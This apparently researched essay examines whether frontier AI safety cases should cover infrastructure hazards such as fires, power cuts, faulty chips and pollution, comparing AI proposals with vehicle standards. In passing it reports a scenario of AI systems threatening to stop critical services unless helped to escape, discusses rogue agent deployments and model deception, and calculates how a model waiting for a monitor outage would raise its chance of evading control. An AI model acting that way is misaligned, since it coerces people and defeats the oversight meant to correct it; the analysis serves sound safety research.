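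The argument depends on physical infrastructure. A large training site needs so much electricity and cooling that it is difficult to hide and fairly easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a state has good reason to act early, because a rival's superintelligent AI could either dominate it or escape everyone's control. To make the arrangement safer, they suggest agreeing on the steps of escalation and building large data centres far from cities.

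Critics doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under this proposal a state would have to attack first, in peacetime, because of what a rival's computers might soon produce.

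Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. A government could miss an advance that came from better algorithms, or bomb a data centre that was doing ordinary work. A credible threat of attack would also encourage developers to spread their computers over many sites or put them underground, which would make sabotage less effective and inspection harder.

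The least certain step in this scenario is the decision to attack a powerful rival's territory. Strikes have already hit data centres in the Gulf, but they happened during an existing war, so they are poor evidence about whether such an attack would start one. A war between two nuclear-armed states could kill millions of people without any further technical failure. The other two scenarios require many safeguards to fail after the initial event, while this one depends mainly on what a few governments decide. It is therefore the most plausible way for deaths to occur on the largest scale, although nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability.

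Such an attack is also only partly an infrastructure harm. The bombs would cause the same damage however well the model worked, but the attacker would be reacting to what the model might later be able to do. Agreements on inspection might therefore reduce this risk, but better fire protection would not.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. Its January 2025 edition described AI as a moderate but rapidly growing contributor to environmental damage and estimated that AI used 10 to 28 per cent of data-centre energy capacity. It also warned that if finance, health care and other critical sectors relied on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt them all at once. This resembles the scenario of lost AI services, although the report focused mainly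 on flaws in the systems themselves rather than on fires or power cuts.

The February 2026 edition has neither section. It covers the labour market and human autonomy under "systemic risks", and it concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That focus makes it easy to overlook harms that do not depend on capability. A section on making society more resilient would still help with some disruptions, whatever their cause.

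The change reflects a narrower scope, not a finding that environmental risks had fallen. Four months later, Saeri and colleagues published a study in which a panel gave environmental harm one of the highest probabilities of catastrophe after mitigation. The panel worked from a fixed list that included environmental harm.

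## What published safety cases cover

In a safety case, a developer explains which dangers a system poses and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Published safety cases and proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, barely cover fires, power cuts or faulty chips. By contrast, the standards for driverless vehicles cover hardware faults in detail, including how many dangerous failures a part may have per billion hours.

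### How a safety case is built

Safety cases began with physical plants when the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In nuclear power and petrochemicals, a regulator must approve a safety case before a company can build or operate a site, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024).

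A collection of test results is not a safety case, and neither is a completed checklist, because neither explains why the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, a hospital might want AI software to sort its overnight chest X-rays so that doctors read the most urgent first. A very small safety case could look like this:

- **Top claim:** the software is safe enough to order the overnight queue.
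- **Setting:** adult chest X-rays at one hospital, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with two radiologists on duty.
- **Sub-claim 1:** patients with urgent findings wait no longer than they did before. The evidence is a trial on 20,000 old X-rays.
- **Sub-claim 2:** a radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours, however the software ranks it. The evidence is six months of reading times.
- **Sub-claim 3:** if the software stops, staff notice within ten minutes and read the X-rays in order of arrival. The evidence is the record of two unannounced drills.
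- **Assumption:** the servers calculate correctly.

This safety case covers an outage under sub-claim 3, with supporting evidence. One of its assumptions is that silent data corruption will not happen. It does not cover a battery fire in the hospital's server room, although it would cover the resulting outage.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims and arguments used in safety cases into types. The hospital's top claim is constrained, meaning it holds only under stated conditions. Sub-claim 1 rests on a comparative argument because it compares the software with the old way of working. Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers is the same type of argument.

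A reviewer would also look for common-cause failures. A power cut might stop the software and also turn off the screens on which radiologists read X-rays. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the standard rule for combining probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

If the four-hour deadline is missed, the fallback in sub-claim 3 is much more likely to fail too, because a shared cause such as a power cut can lead to both. A safety case that multiplied the separate probabilities of these failures would underestimate the chance of both happening.

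### Two founding proposals for frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues wrote one of the first detailed proposals for frontier AI. They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make as models become more powerful:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but monitoring and other restrictions would prevent it.
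- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

The developer first describes the system and where it will operate, then lists unacceptable outcomes and justifies any assumptions about the setting. In the remaining steps, the developer estimates the risk from small groups of AI systems and from interactions between those groups.

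It is unclear how infrastructure fits into this scheme. In their summary, Clymer and colleagues define the system as all the AI systems and "supporting infrastructure" that a developer wants to deploy. Their later definition lists AI models, other software and people, but also includes whatever components the AI needs to work safely, which could include a generator.

Their definition of causing a catastrophe is much narrower. It covers only catastrophes that would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems, by which they mean software. An accidental battery explosion at a data centre would not qualify, however many people it killed.

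Clymer and colleagues recognise that losing an AI service could be disastrous. In one of their scenarios, AI systems that help run hospitals, electricity grids and food supplies go "on strike" and threaten to stop working unless developers help them escape. A power cut could stop the same services without any misbehaviour by the AI. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to estimate the chance of a strike, but not the chance of an ordinary outage with the same effect.

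Buhl and colleagues also focus on catastrophic risks, which they define as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They chose these risks because companies' existing safety policies focus on them, but they note that safety cases could address other risks too.

One proposal includes a sketch of a safety case for a model that anyone can use through a free online account. The sketch specifies the model's size, how much computation went into training it and how an AI assistant will monitor its users, but not the data centre, chips or power supply. The target is a probability below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

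That target would exclude nearly all the infrastructure harms on record, even if the sketch described the data centre. The fire in Daejeon injured one person. The deaths from air pollution that Han and colleagues modelled would come from thousands of machines over a year, so they are not a single event and no single model would cause them.

### Templates from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024. Its researchers built on Clymer and colleagues' categories. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks, and a later sketch from the institute sets out a control argument.

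Control arguments depend more on infrastructure than inability arguments do. A model that cannot carry out a cyberattack still cannot do so during a power cut, but a control argument relies on monitors running and staff receiving the alerts.

Clymer and colleagues' method for estimating risk shows where an outage would enter. If a model keeps trying to cause a catastrophe until it either succeeds or gets caught, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds first is:

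P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of attempts, 1 per cent succeed, and the rest fail unnoticed. The model then has about a 1.1 per cent chance of succeeding before it is caught. If the monitor is offline half the time, it catches only 45 per cent of attempts, and the model's chance doubles to about 2.2 per cent. The increase could be larger, because attempts would probably succeed more often with the monitor off, and a capable model might wait for an outage. A control argument therefore assumes some level of monitor uptime, even if the developer never states it.

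Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyberattack template for a different reason. It claims that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and offers evidence for this, but gives no argument connecting the two. They think this misses the main purpose of a safety case.

### Company frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's policy for managing risks from all its frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system. Anthropic calls its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary approach to catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

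Anthropic also publishes risk reports under this policy. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's "activities as a whole" instead of a single model. It covers four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research that speeds up technology dangerously, help with known chemical or biological weapons, and help with new ones. The ratings range from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

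All four risks depend on a model's capabilities or behavior. Anthropic says it considers other risks important and deals with them elsewhere, for example in its usage policy and its research on society. But it also concludes in its summary that its continued AI development passes "a societal cost-benefit test", and the only costs it mentions in reaching that conclusion are the four risks. A full test would also include the pollution from the power that Anthropic's models use.

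Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more explicit argument. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". An appendix describes the company's internal monitoring, which includes reviewing a model's actions afterwards and measures that can block an action before it happens.

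No heading in that section mentions power, cooling, fire or faulty chips. The text about monitoring could still discuss what happens when a monitor stops, since a heading gives only the main subject. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning Anthropic thinks it has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether those include a failure of the monitoring equipment.

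METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Their task did not include inspecting computers or buildings.

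In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission. Data centres matter to this risk because rogue agents would need computers to run on. The assessment is about who controls those computers, which is a separate problem from a fire in a data centre.

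### Protecting the weights and protecting the building

The frontier AI documents come closest to covering physical infrastructure when they discuss the security of model weights. Anthropic's February report has an appendix on the subject, and the August report lists it among the blocking measures. Weight security is meant to stop a thief from copying a model and using it without the developer's safeguards, for instance to help make a weapon.

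Clymer and colleagues treat this as an assumption about the setting that the developer must justify. They suggest that outside auditors test the developer's security by attacking it. One of their example claims is that all the weights will stay on the developer's servers, which does not cover physical hazards to the servers themselves, such as fire.

Some measures can help prevent both theft and fires, such as a guard at the gate who keeps out thieves and arsonists. But many measures that protect model weights, such as limiting how much data can leave a server, do nothing about an overheated battery, and fire precautions such as sprinklers and gaps between battery racks don't stop hackers.

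Weight security and building safety can also conflict. A door that locks when the power fails keeps intruders out but could trap a worker during a fire. Security rules kept fire inspectors out in Daejeon. A developer could therefore have excellent weight security and a dangerous building, so evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

### Vehicle standards

Developers of driverless vehicles can draw on several standards that cover different parts of safety. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It is meant to prevent defects like Tesla's overstressed steering boards.

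Engineers using ISO 26262 first rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause injury, and how easily a driver could control the car. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car has no driver to correct a fault, which generally raises the level.

At level D, the standard's usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures an hour, or ten per billion hours. The target applies to each safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its brakes", and it enters the safety case as a sub-claim:

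- **Claim:** random hardware faults will make the car lose its brakes less than ten times per billion hours.
- **Evidence on parts:** the brake computer's components fail 500 times per billion hours in total.
- **Evidence on safeguards:** in tests with deliberate faults, 99 per cent of failures are harmless or trigger a backup in time.
- **Result:** five dangerous failures per billion hours, which meets the target.

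A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driven 12 hours a day, drives about 13 million hours a year. At exactly the target rate, it would have one such failure about every seven or eight years. The standard's figures are meant mainly for comparing designs, so they are not reliable forecasts of accidents.

A shared power supply can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a car has two brake computers, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, which is right at the target. But if both draw power from one cable that fails once in a million hours, the car loses both computers about 100 times more often than the target allows. ISO 26262 therefore also requires engineers to look for failures that are not independent.

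Silent data corruption is harder to cover in a safety case. Google's figures for data centres work out to an average of about 916 wrong outputs per billion hours across good and bad chips, about 92 times the level D target. This does not mean that cars miss the target, because car computers are different and most wrong outputs do no harm.

If one wrong output in 92 were dangerous, the fleet would just meet the target on average, but the one car in 1,000 with a bad chip would have a failure rate a thousand times the target. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the operator can find the bad chips, as well as a low average failure rate.

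ISO 26262 excludes most fires. It covers a battery fire caused by a malfunction in safety-related electronics, but not one caused by a defect inside a cell. Other vehicle regulations and battery standards deal with those.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A car's cameras may work perfectly and the car may still misjudge the depth of water on a road, as in Waymo's flooding recall. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, the term NHTSA used for cars that cannot deal with emergency scenes. Engineers have to look for conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour, which could include a dark traffic signal.

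UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who commented on the San Francisco stoppage, led the drafting. Its scope includes sensors, software, maintenance, communications and the people who support the vehicle remotely. It sets no numerical limit on risk and leaves the developer to justify one. A developer that follows the standard should have addressed the loss of a network connection, but how well would depend on whether anyone had considered hundreds of cars needing help at once.

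Two companies have published outlines of their own safety cases. In 2021 Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, released a framework with five main claims. These include that the vehicle is "fail-safe", meaning acceptably safe when something breaks, and "resilient" to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. In 2023 Waymo engineers described an approach that groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. Buhl and colleagues cite the Waymo paper as evidence that the industry already uses safety cases.

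Both documents explicitly include infrastructure failures, but they mostly explain how the company builds its argument and do not provide the full evidence for each claim. For example, an outsider can see that Aurora intends to show that its lorries cope with a failed computer, but cannot check the failure rates or repeat the tests.

### Attempts to join the two traditions

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, which has a long history of research on safety cases, argue that frontier AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. A safety case should begin when engineers start designing a system and continue until they take it out of use, but most proposals for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model.

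How much of a system's life a safety case covers affects which infrastructure harms it could include. xAI's turbines in Memphis polluted the air while powering training, before users had the resulting model. A case that begins at release would leave out that pollution, and one that ends when the company withdraws the model would leave out servers discarded afterward. A case covering the system's whole life could include both.

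Feakins and colleagues also recommend a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The responsible company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Catalytic controls on a new gas turbine would be a strong candidate under this principle, because Qiang and colleagues found that the long-term health benefits of these controls would exceed their cost.

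The integrity levels in ISO 26262 and the capability levels in AI companies' frameworks both link greater danger to stricter requirements. An integrity level requires equipment to work more reliably as the consequences of failure get worse. A capability level usually requires stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, without limiting how often those safeguards may fail. A failure-rate target for monitors would be a natural way to bring hardware into a frontier AI safety case.

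Even so, the example at the end of the paper includes no infrastructure hazards. Its case that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" covers two dangers, weapons capabilities and a model that deceives its developer. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but it shows that a better method does not by itself widen the list of hazards.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards combining the two traditions. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The approach applies to both frontier models and narrow systems, such as software that reads scans, and considers the whole system in its setting. It keeps established principles from safety engineering, including traceability, which means that a reader can follow each claim back to its evidence, and risk proportionality, which means that greater risks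 need stronger assurance.

The developer of the hospital's X-ray software would have reason to include the servers, the network and the staff who take over in an outage in a whole-system safety case, but would still have to decide where the system ends. If it ends at the hospital's network connection, the case would not cover the cloud company's battery room.

### Documents against hazards

In the table, "covered" means that a document makes or requires an argument about the hazard. "Assumed" means that the argument depends on the equipment working but does not show that it will. "Absent" means that neither applies. For Anthropic's reports, "no heading" means only that no section title names the hazard.

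| Document | Hardware faults | Loss of power, network or service | Fire or pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Assumed: the system includes "supporting infrastructure" | Covered only if AI systems cause it, as in the "strike" scenario | Absent: a catastrophe needs "direct involvement" of AI |
| Buhl and colleagues, example case | Absent: the specification lists "architecture, training process, safeguards, access" | Absent from the same specification | Absent from the example, although "environmental damage" can count as catastrophic |
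| *Safety case template for frontier AI* | Outside its subject, cyberattack capability | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No heading | No heading | No heading, and outside the four listed risks |
| Anthropic, August 2026, misalignment section | No heading | No heading; the monitoring in section 2.23 needs working servers | No heading |
| Feakins and colleagues, example case | Absent: the two hazards are weapons capabilities and deception | Absent, for the same reason | Absent, for the same reason |
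| ISO 26262 | Covered: failure-rate targets | Covered for electronics inside the vehicle | Fire covered only if an electronic malfunction causes it |
| ISO 21448 | Absent: ISO 26262 deals with faults | Covered if a working car responds unsafely, for example to a dark signal | Absent |
| UL 4600 | Covered: requirements on dependability | Covered: requirements on communications and remote support | Depends on the hazards the developer identifies |
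| Aurora's framework | Covered: the "fail-safe" claim | Covered: the "fail-safe" and "resilient" claims | Not named in the five main claims |
| Waymo's approach | Covered: hazards from the vehicle's architecture | Covered: hazards from operation in service | No separate category |

The vehicle documents cover hardware much better than the frontier AI documents do, partly because a failed part in a moving car can kill someone within seconds. They contain little about pollution, and they focus more on the vehicle than on the data centre that helps run it.

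A hazard that is absent from a public document may still receive attention. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report, and it removed a whole appendix from the public version of the February report. Much of the equipment that runs Anthropic's models belongs to cloud companies, which have their own fire plans, insurers and maintenance contracts. Those companies would normally hold the inspection records for a battery room, and a risk report about a model's behaviour would be an unlikely place to publish them.

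## Is it a mistake to leave infrastructure out?

People who defend leaving power, fire and faulty chips out of frontier AI safety cases think other rules and specialists already deal with these hazards. Critics think nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without looking at everything it depends on. It is harder to dispute the narrower argument that some claims about a model's behaviour are true only while the hardware works.

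### The case for leaving it out

Fire, pollution, vehicle and grid regulators already have rules for most of the equipment or are writing them. Their officials usually know far more about batteries or exhaust than people who test language models do.

The harms are also familiar, and most are limited in scale. The Daejeon fire was very expensive, but it injured one person. Losing control of a highly capable AI system could be far worse, and nobody has a proven way to prevent it. A rough comparison shows why this matters to people with limited time. Han and colleagues used a model to estimate that air pollution from US data centres caused 433 deaths in 2023. AI may have accounted for about 85 of them. If the chance of AI killing a million people is more than about one in 12,000 each year, the expected deaths from that risk exceed 85 a year. The comparison leaves out other countries and other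 infrastructure harms, but including them would probably not change the result for anyone who takes loss of control seriously.

A safety case also needs a claim that someone can test. An evaluator can check whether a model helps novices carry out a cyberattack, but nobody could test the claim that an AI system harms no one at any stage from mining its materials to disposing of its hardware. Buhl and colleagues make scope one of the four components of a safety case because an argument is valid only under stated conditions.

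Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give related reasons in *International AI Safety Report 2026* for concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Dividing the work this way is sensible if others cover the risks the report leaves out.

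### The case for including it

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from a whole system, including its operators and managers. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, teaches that reliability and safety are different. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates this with weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition, by contrast, can be reliable but unsafe, since an accurate system can help a government persecute people.

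Dobbe was responding to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose glossary defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". A battery fire would not count as a safety problem under that definition, because a fire is not an output.

Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. Waymo's dependence on a limited number of remote agents fits this definition well, because it was harmless until a citywide power cut in San Francisco, when the company's robotaxis stopped.

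One objection to analyzing the "whole system" is that it has no clear boundary. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) proposes including the conditions for an accident over which the designers have some control. Waymo could not prevent the substation fire, but it could decide how its cars and staff responded to a blackout. xAI chose its turbines and could have fitted pollution controls to all of them. The rule is less helpful for more distant parts of the supply chain. A developer has some influence over where its suppliers buy tantalum, so a chatbot's safety case might have to cover a Congolese mine.

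Evidence that this approach works for AI is still limited. Dobbe's main examples are predictive policing, a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a Dutch benefits scandal, all of which concern people and institutions more than power or cooling. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted Leveson's hazard analysis method to the development and use of AI. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which favours Leveson's approach, still lists its usefulness for AI systems as an open question.

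Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that complex systems often fail because engineers considered only the equipment or the algorithm. They want developers to assess the global infrastructure that delivers an AI service, and cite the CrowdStrike failure as an example of an infrastructure failure. They add that these failures use up part of a "risk budget", the total risk that people are willing to accept.

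For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats a one in ten million yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Suppose a developer puts the risk from its model's behaviour at 0.8 in ten million, and the risk from a long outage at hospitals that depend on the model at 0.5 in ten million. Each risk is below the limit, but together they exceed it, at about 1.3 in ten million. If the developer leaves out the outage, it will therefore allow its model too much risk.

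### What incident data add

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report based on records in the AI Incident Database, identifies six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm where it is used.

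Chicago's gunfire detector is an example of integration harm. It sent police to about 70 alerts a day, and an evaluation found that they then responded more slowly to emergency calls. Hoffmann concludes that model-based approaches alone could neglect integration harm and failures of oversight in particular. Testing the detector's accuracy, for instance, would not have revealed the slower response.

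This finding supports including infrastructure only by analogy. Hoffmann used CSET's narrow definition of AI harm and explicitly left out the effects of AI's energy use, so the study could not have found that safety work neglects turbine exhaust.

Hoffmann also reports that harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved AI failures, and many of the cases she describes involve simple systems built for one task. But frontier safety cases are about models more capable than any in the records, and past incidents provide little evidence about those models.

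### How each side can reply

People who want to include infrastructure can accept that loss of control is the larger danger and still reject the conclusion that infrastructure should be left out. The size of a risk does not determine where an extra hour of work does the most good. Pollution controls on the turbines in Southaven would prevent most of the modelled deaths there, and alignment researchers would not be the ones installing them. Work on infrastructure and work on loss of control therefore compete less than the argument about scarce attention suggests, although both need time from managers and reviewers.

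They can also question whether the most testable claims are the most important ones. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed. A safety case can therefore fail because it omits a hazard, even if every claim in it has been thoroughly tested.

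Defenders of a narrow scope can fairly reply that adding hazards to the list does not make anyone manage them well. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for less policy attention on existential risks, partly because they thought human-level AI was remote. AI has advanced quickly since then, so someone who rejects that forecast has reason to reject their priorities too. But their advice on system boundaries does not depend on the forecast.

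Much of the dispute is about what a safety case should claim. A developer that claims only that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon does not need to discuss batteries, but one that claims its AI service is safe for hospitals does, because an outage could hurt patients.

### Two safeguards on one power supply

Even a safety case that is only about behaviour can depend on hardware. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, either of which can stop a dangerous action: a program that monitors the model, and an operator who watches it separately. Each fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together with a probability of:

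0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

Now suppose that both need the same power supply, which is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year. Both fail whenever the power does, and they can still fail together by chance at other times:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11 per cent

The joint failure rate is now eleven times higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time would hardly reveal this, because each one's failure rate rises only from 1 to about 1.1 per cent.

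The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Design | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Independent safeguards, no power faults | 0.01% |
| Shared power supply | 0.11% |
| Shared supply, each safeguard ten times more reliable | 0.10% |
| Shared supply, power faults ten times rarer | 0.02% |
| Separate supplies that fail independently | 0.012% |

Making both safeguards ten times better barely reduces the risk, while a second power supply removes nearly all the added risk. A developer that studied only the model and its monitor would probably spend its money on better safeguards instead of a second power supply.

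Safeguards can share hardware as well as power. Lin and Zhang describe AI systems as a stack of layers in which faults in lower layers spread to higher ones. A processor glitch can crash the operating system and then every program running on it, including a monitor. Two monitors on chips with the same defect might also make the same mistake, and silent data corruption would give no warning of it.

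The calculation overstates the risk if a power cut that stops the safeguards also stops the model, because a model that is switched off cannot do anything dangerous. If the model kept running in only a tenth of power faults, the probability of an unguarded model would be about 0.02 per cent rather than 0.11 per cent. The danger is greatest when the AI has its own power supply and the safeguard does not. Robotaxis, for example, run on batteries, while their remote assistance depends on a network. An AI agent could also keep working in one data centre after its monitor in another has failed.

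Leveson would distrust the figure of 0.1 per cent anyway. Dobbe's account of her work recommends setting constraints on a system instead of relying on low probabilities. For example, a constraint could forbid the model to act unless its monitor has replied within the past second. An engineer can test this by unplugging the monitor, without knowing how often the power fails. However, every monitor outage then interrupts the service, which may be acceptable for a coding assistant but dangerous for a system that controls a patient's breathing.

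### Who regulates a battery room?

Lithium-ion batteries in South Korean data centres caused two serious fires in three years. These fires are a test of the claim that other rules already cover infrastructure.

The first fire broke out in October 2022 at a data centre in Pangyo and took down services run by Kakao, a large internet company. Asia Economy's *'Kakao Incident' Pangyo Data Center... Passed 57 Safety Inspections* reported that none of the inspections had included the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that burned. The country already had inspectors and rules, but nobody had applied them to the UPS.

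The science ministry responded by bringing data centres into the government's disaster-response system. Lim, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Includes Data Centers and Digital Services*, called data centres a former blind spot. From July 2023, large platforms and data-centre operators had new duties on disaster prevention, training and recovery, according to W.Media's *Data centers in Korea Subject To New Disaster Management* (2023). The duties applied to online services with more than ten million daily users or more than 2 per cent of traffic. Asia Economy pointed out that these thresholds measure popularity and include services that have little to do with public safety.

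The second fire was in Daejeon, at a data centre that belonged to the government itself. The table lists who was responsible for each part of the risk.

| Part of the risk | Responsible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fire safety in the server rooms | National fire agency | An official at the site turned its inspectors away |
| Electrical work on the batteries | Contractors and the data centre's managers | An unregistered firm worked on a live rack |
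| Choice of contractor | Public procurement authorities | A rule requiring relevant experience came only after the fire |
| Backup for government services | Interior ministry | A backup centre first discussed in 2008 had still not opened |
| Disease reporting during an outage | Health officials | They had to collect urgent reports by telephone |

Every part had someone in charge, but as far as published accounts show, no one was required to check before the work began whether one spark could stop 647 systems at once. State auditors examined the whole chain of failures, but they published their findings almost a year after the fire. 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, reports that the auditors also blamed a poor first response and weak backup and recovery arrangements.

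The backup centre, in the city of Gongju, had run into budget shortages and other problems. Critics said the centre could have reduced the damage, according to Asia Economy's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*. No fire inspector could have fixed the lack of a backup, because the fire hazard was ordinary and the danger to the public came from having nowhere else to run the services.

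The authorities are now closing some of these gaps. Since June 2026, only firms with a relevant record can bid for public work on lithium batteries, according to 이데일리's *제2의 국자원 화재, 제도적으로 막는다* (2026). The interior ministry is also moving batteries out of the server rooms. It plans to have disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검* (2026).

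For the electrical work, it is fair to argue that South Korea needed to enforce its rules and that another document would not have cut the power to the rack. This argument for keeping infrastructure out of AI safety cases is less convincing for the backup, because putting so many services in one building broke no fire code.

The two fires happened in one country and did not involve AI, so they cannot show how often rules fail elsewhere. But there have been similar gaps in the rules for other hazards. Mississippi exempted xAI's turbines from air permits, and US grid standards did not require data centres to stay connected during the voltage dip of July 2026. So having a regulator is weak evidence that a hazard is under control. A developer should at least find out whether the inspectors were able to enter the site.

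### Widening the safety case

One remedy is for developers to include infrastructure in their own safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) ask regulators to encourage assurance cases for whole deployed systems. For high-risk uses, they also call for rules that promote or require external monitoring, diverse components, partitions between them and fail-safe mechanisms. An assurance case for the whole system requires one team to consider how the parts interact, which gives it a chance to notice that two safeguards share a power supply.

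Including infrastructure in a safety case would be expensive. The developer would need maintenance records from cloud companies and wiring plans from builders, and these companies may regard such documents as secret. The developer would also need reviewers who understand batteries as well as language models. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that people in established industries already question whether safety cases are worth their substantial cost.

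A longer safety case can also make people feel safer than they are. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash and criticised a "culture of paper safety". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says that employees in such a culture write elaborate arguments but spend little time making anything safer.

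Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without them. A better test would compare similar oil platforms with and without safety cases. The Nimrod report is more troubling because it examined how the safety case itself went wrong.

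### A separate case for the facility

The company that runs the data centre could instead write its own safety case. There is a precedent in offshore energy, where Britain has required safety cases for installations under regulations dating from 1992. The operator already has the inspection records and controls the batteries, generators and cooling. A data centre with 20 AI customers would need one facility case, but if the developers' cases were widened to cover infrastructure, 20 developers might each have to describe the same battery room.

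The operator and whoever reviewed the case would bear the cost. An AI safety institute would be a poor choice of reviewer, and a fire service might not want to judge cooling or backup power. A small operator might struggle to afford the work.

Splitting the argument into a facility case and a developer's case could create another problem by separating parts of a system that affect one another. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" for this reason. The facility might correctly promise power 99.9 per cent of the time, and the developer might correctly report that each safeguard works 99 per cent of the time, yet the safeguards could still fail together eleven times as often as the developer expected.

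### Assumptions with an owner

The easiest remedy is to keep the safety case narrow but list the infrastructure it depends on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what is inside the system's boundary, what belongs to its environment and what is out of scope. It also recommends recording how the system could change while the safety claim applies.

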